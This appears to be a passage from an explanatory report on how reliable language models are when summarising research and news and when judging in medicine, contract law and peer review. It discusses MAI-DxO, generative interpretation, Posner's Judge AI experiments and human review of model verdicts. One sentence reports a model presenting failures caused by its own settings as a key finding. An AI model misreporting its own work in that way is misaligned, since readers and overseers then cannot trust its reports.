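Baumgärtel and colleagues then tested a panel of three LLM judges on the same 80 summaries. The panel's ratings had an average correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ratings, while a typical expert's correlation with the other experts was 0.82. This sounds like strong evidence that the panel can replace experts, but the choice of summaries made the task easy. Suppose the experts ranked all 40 summaries by the good models above all 40 by the bad ones, and a judge gave every summary in the first group a 5 and every one in the second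 a 1. Ranks from 1 to 80 have a standard deviation of 23.1, and the judge's two tied ranks, 20.5 and 60.5, have one of 20. The correlation would be

$$\rho=\frac{20}{23.1}\approx0.87$$

A judge that noticed no differences within either group could therefore match the panel's result. The test shows that the panel can tell a good summary from a very bad one, but not that it would notice "reduced" becoming "reduces" in a well-written summary.

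The panel's ratings for consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency were so closely correlated that they mostly measured overall quality. Its ranking of all 62 methods had almost no correlation (0.09) with the ranking based on factual consistency. The researchers attribute this to the automatic measures giving higher scores to copied sentences. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experts did not rate any of the simple copying programs, so their ratings cannot show which ranking is the better guide to faithfulness.

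### Newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so those models may make fewer errors than the studies report. The evidence on newer systems is less direct. According to UA.News, the retest of 20 models found that new models have almost stopped inventing academic references. Errors in judging what matters may be harder to fix. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own settings as a key finding.

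ChatEurope (2026), a project by European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of news articles. Its team began with the fastest language model and found that the answers left out details from the articles. A slower, more capable model did clearly better. The team gives no error rates, but its experience suggests that limiting a chatbot to trusted sources does not prevent omissions.

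### When to open the source

Summaries are useful for deciding what to read. If a summary overstates a paper's findings, a researcher who goes on to read the paper loses only a little time. An omission is more serious, because she may skip a paper she needed. A systematic review is supposed to find all the relevant studies, so a researcher conducting one should check a sample of the papers she rejected based on their summaries.

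The risk of error grows with the number of summaries someone combines without reading the papers. When simply asked for a summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a generalized conclusion for 22% of the medical abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. If errors were independent, the chance that ten summaries would all avoid this error at that rate would be $0.78^{10}$, or about 8%. Even at a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one such error in ten summaries would be about 40%.

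Anyone who plans to quote a person, choose a treatment or publish an accusation based on an AI summary should check the source first. This can be quick when the model was given the text to summarize. For a medical trial, a reader can compare the summary with the paper on who took part, what the treatment was compared with, how long the trial lasted and how firmly the authors stated their conclusion. This comparison would be enough to catch the hay fever error.

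News answers take longer to check, and some of the EBU's journalists needed several hours for a single one. The risk also depends on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. For a story that is still changing, it is usually quicker to read a recent news report than to check the assistant's answer.

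## Language models as judges in law, medicine and peer review

Readers can check an AI summary against its source, but professional verdicts are often harder to check. A biopsy or the course of an illness may later show whether a diagnosis was right. A court seldom finds out what two companies meant by a disputed clause, and a judge also has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge. Scientific conferences ask reviewers which papers to accept, and experts often disagree.

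### Diagnosing patients from their records

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in the journal *Science*. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the system starts with a short description of a patient's complaint. Language models in different roles then discuss possible diagnoses, ask for information, order tests and revise their list as results arrive.

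Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians who could use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

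The tests that MAI-DxO ordered also had an estimated cost of only a third to a half of those the physicians ordered.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases correctly, at an estimated $8,400 per case. Adding Microsoft's system raised accuracy by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

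The size of the gap depends heavily on the physicians used as the baseline. In 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO had diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the same journal, more than four times the physicians' rate. In the Science study, MAI-DxO scored almost the same, but this was only 2.3 times the physicians' rate. Even in that study, the physicians worked alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or a team. For a patient in a town without specialists, though, a generalist working alone may be the realistic alternative.

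The choice of cases also affects the results. Medical journals tend to publish rare or puzzling cases, so a doctor's habit of suspecting common illnesses first counts against her in tests that use them, though it serves most patients well. The emergency cases came from patients who had been admitted to a hospital and had a final diagnosis, so they left out the people doctors sent home, many of whom had nothing seriously wrong. Suppose two of every 100 people with a headache have a dangerous condition, and a system wrongly suspects it in 10% of the others. It would send about ten people for unnecessary scans, and a test made up of admitted patients would not reveal this.

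*Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that another AI agent supplied the patient details in the study from existing records. Libnanews adds that the system could generate an answer where a record contained none. Nobody examined or spoke to a patient during the study. A real patient might forget a symptom, play it down or misunderstand the question, and a doctor in the room might notice that the patient looked ill.

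Some of the recorded diagnoses used as the answer key were themselves mistaken judgements. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the full collection's 488 emergency records and corrected 13 of the diagnoses. If the other 417 records had the same error rate, about 76 more diagnoses would be wrong. Such errors would lower both sides' scores, so they probably don't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The study measured whether diagnoses were correct, not whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system alongside their standard treatment. Researchers will compare its advice with doctors' decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expects major deployments in 2027. The existing results justify running the Boston study but are a weak basis for letting the system diagnose patients without a doctor.

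### Asking a model what a contract means

In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court was considering whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" applied to installing an in-ground trampoline. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered yes. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote separately that judges should consider consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words.

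The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman set out a fuller version of the proposal in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argued that models learn from far more examples of ordinary usage than a dictionary editor can consult, and are cheap enough for courts and parties with little money to use. Judges would use the models as tools and make the final decision themselves.

One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing date counted. When they gave the agreement to an OpenAI model and looked at its probabilities for the next word, "second" had a probability of 94.72% and "first" had 0.68%.

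Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, repeated this test with a later version of the same model, which favoured "first" by more than two to one. The later model favoured "first" when the answer began "The … filing", but made "second" five times as likely when it began "The date of the … filing". When they made the question multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models mostly picked option A, whichever date it contained. GPT-4 models avoided this mistake, but swapping the spouses' names changed how often they gave no definite answer, from about 50% to 80%.

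The trampoline answer was just as easy to change. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model Newsom's questions 1,000 times, and it answered "yes" twice as often as "no". When they replaced "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" with "whats landscaping mean?", it answered "no" six times as often as "yes".

Grimmelmann and colleagues also re-examined a case about whether the word "flood" in an insurance policy covered man-made floods, such as those from the canal breaches after Hurricane Katrina. Arbel and Hoffman had measured how close the policy's wording was to various natural and man-made causes in the numerical representations that models use. This method requires choosing where to measure from and how to rescale the results. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried two reasonable options for each choice. Of the four resulting charts, one supported the appeals court, one contradicted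 it, one was inconclusive and one failed a basic quality check.

They call this sensitivity to irrelevant details the reliability gap. The second problem they identify, the epistemic gap, would remain even if a model always gave the same answer, because nobody would know whether that answer measured what a court needs to know. For example, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky found that Claude agreed with the Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases, and wrote that he was often more persuaded by Claude than by the Court. Claude's accuracy was 73% if the Court's decisions are treated as correct, but the comparison no longer measures accuracy if Claude may be right where the two differ.

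All these tests used old models. Current ones are far more capable, but their answers can still be unstable. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's interpretation, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In Vardi and Sedoc's tests, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol changed a quarter of its recommendations across repeated and reworded questions. A court that relied on one answer to one prompt would still be taking a serious risk.

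### An answer key made from real contracts

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded to the second objection by making an answer key. They hid one clause of a real contract and asked people and models to predict its terms. In one contract, a talent agency had booked a musician who cancelled the show after a fall. Readers chose among four answers about whether the agency would still get its commission. The hidden clause entitled the agency to it unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

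Across three contracts, 465 lay readers chose the right answer 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models 88% on average. The models averaged 87% on 119 other contracts, most of which were filed too recently to have been in the training data of the two models whose cut-off dates are public.

However, the models were still right 68% of the time when Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title, because many contracts contain the usual terms for their type. When the researchers instead rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models chose the original answer only 60% of the time, which suggests that they responded to the text when they had it.

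Models could also reach the right verdict while misunderstanding the clause. In a contract for plastic bottles, models correctly answered in 84 runs that the buyer had to pay for unwanted stock, but they did not identify the correct price in any of those runs. Most chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract. People did much better on the price question.

Unusual terms caused most of the errors. In the larger set, the models were correct about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule and 60% when it did not. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a company transfer its licence to anyone without asking the owner. A court that relied on several models could therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them and impose the usual terms on parties who had negotiated different ones.

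This matters because the contracts that reach court may not be typical. If half of them had unusual terms, the models would be about 77% accurate at these rates. That could still be better than lawyers, but the lawyers answered questions about only three contracts, which is too few to tell.

The hidden clauses provide correct answers to check against, which earlier work lacked, but only on points the parties had agreed on. Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is no shared intention to recover where the parties disagreed or deliberately left a question open. They propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that either side can contest, and that parties name a model in the contract. Naming one would prevent each side from choosing a model that favours it. However, contracts can outlast models, and OpenAI has already withdrawn the one that gave "second" a probability of 94.72%.

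### Following precedent more strictly than judges do

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

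In another experiment, which Posner described in a 2026 lecture, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Such strictness is a merit if a judge's job is to apply the same rules to everyone. A defendant shouldn't get a harsher decision because the judge dislikes him, and people can plan better when they can predict what a court will do. But strictness is a fault if judges are also supposed to notice when a rule produces an unjust result that its makers did not foresee. Posner leans towards the second view, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

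The comparison with students is suggestive, but it assumes that judges differ from students because experience has improved their judgement. Experience could also have made them more confident about following their sympathies. With only about eight judges per version of the case and no agreed right answer, the experiment shows how the judges and GPT-4o differed but not which judged better. The choice-of-law experiment is stronger evidence for the models, because some of the judges' answers there were clearly wrong.

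Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) makes the related objection that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This would trouble a reliabilist less than it would the losing party, who needs reasons to dispute on appeal.

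Human judges' stated reasons are open to a similar doubt. Posner thinks published opinions give an "official story" that often differs from how judges really decide. If so, the reasons in an opinion matter partly because other people can test them, whatever went on in the judge's mind. An appeals court could test a model's reasons in the same way, but it could not hold the model accountable for them.

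The case for delegating decisions to language models is strongest where people would otherwise wait years for a decision or get none. Unikowsky proposes that a model make the first decision on veterans' claims for benefits, with a right of appeal to a human judge. Officials could adjust the model's prompt until it granted a satisfactory share of claims. That would be cheap and quick, but officials would then be deciding a political question, how generous the programme should be, through a prompt that few veterans would ever see.

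Private arbitration, in which the parties agree on who will decide their dispute, may adopt AI sooner than courts do. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI platform. The company behind another platform, Arbitrus.ai, tested it on 100 invented disputes. Human reviewers checked whether the authorities it cited existed and were relevant, and whether each decision fully resolved the dispute. These checks would catch fabricated citations, but a decision could pass them all and still favour the wrong side.

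### Advice for scientific reviewers

Peer reviewers advise conferences and journals on which papers to publish, and tell authors how to improve them. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two independent committees reached different decisions on about 25% of papers.

If each committee accepts 50 of the same 200 papers and they disagree about 50, then half the papers each one accepts were rejected by the other. Had both chosen at random, they would have disagreed about 75 papers on average, so the committees did better than chance. But a program that rejected every paper would also disagree with each committee about only 50 papers, so an AI reviewer's agreement with a committee would not by itself show that it could recognise good research.

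Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, avoided this problem by having a model comment on the reviews instead of judging the papers. They ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another large AI conference, which received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a review and the paper, looking for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It sent suggested changes only to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

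In one case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system generated a comment saying that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Comments like this were rare because the system had to quote the passage the reviewer had missed. Most suggestions were requests for more detail.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. This result probably overstates the improvement, because Thakkar and colleagues selected reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions. The revisions in the trial were also about 80 words longer on average, and the team cites research showing that people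 tend to rate longer reviews more highly.

The feedback did not clearly change which papers the conference accepted. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points. So the trial gives good evidence that a model can prompt reviewers to be more specific, but it doesn't show that they judged the papers better.

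There is a reasonable case for giving models a larger part in peer review. Submissions to ICLR rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and the feedback cost only about 50 cents per review. Thakkar and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 308 researchers who received comments from GPT-4 on their papers. Just over 57% found the comments helpful, and 82% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. A model could easily do better than a hurried reviewer from another field.

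If conferences use language models to review papers, they may all rely on the same few models. Suppose a good but unusual paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference, and the committees decide independently. It then has an 87.5% chance of acceptance by at least one of three conferences. If all three rely on a model that tends to rate such papers poorly, it may never be published. Disagreement between human reviewers frustrates authors, but it means that a good paper rejected by one committee may be accepted by another.

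### Whether the person in charge corrects the model

Keeping a person in charge means different things in the three fields.

| Field | Who could notice a mistake | Who answers for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient and later doctors, if the illness develops or a test contradicts the diagnosis | The treating doctor and the hospital |
| Law | The losing side and an appeals court, if they know what the model contributed | The judge who signs the decision |
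| Peer review | The authors, when they reply to the reviews | The conference's organisers, since the reviewers are usually anonymous |

A signature shows who is responsible for a verdict, but that person may not have improved it. Let $m$ be the share of a model's verdicts that are right. Let $u$ be the share of its wrong verdicts that a reviewer corrects, and $v$ the share of its right verdicts that she replaces with wrong ones. After her review, the share of right verdicts is

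$$m(1-v)+(1-m)u$$

This is higher than $m$ only when

$$\frac{u}{v}>\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one. This ratio rises as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of the model's diagnoses, corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones and overturns 12 of the 80 right ones. She has caught 40% of the errors, but the number of correct diagnoses falls to 76. If she had endorsed everything, it would have stayed at 80, with all 20 errors uncaught.

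A hospital could measure both rates by recording the model's diagnosis, the doctor's decision and what the illness turned out to be. It might find that doctors should overrule the model on some conditions and not on others. Courts usually can't do this because they have no later record of the right answer.

Judges may also consult a model mainly for reassurance. Newsom reported that ChatGPT's definition of landscaping "aligned with" what he already thought. If a judge accepts a model's answer when it matches her own view and dismisses it when it doesn't, consulting the model can make her more confident but can't correct her mistakes. She could guard against this by writing down her interpretation first, then trying several wordings of the question and publishing all the answers.

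Because Newsom published his exchange with ChatGPT, Grimmelmann and colleagues could show that a casual rewording would probably have produced the opposite answer. Posner expects many judges to use such tools without always acknowledging it, and when they don't acknowledge it, the losing side would have no exchange to test. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint on AI and judicial authority, warns that if a model decides a case alone, its developer may retrain or replace it before the appeal.

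For a case that could go either way, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That argument is possible only if the person who signs the decision has considered the case and can explain it. His reason doesn't depend on accuracy, since a person may be no more likely than a model to be right in such a case.
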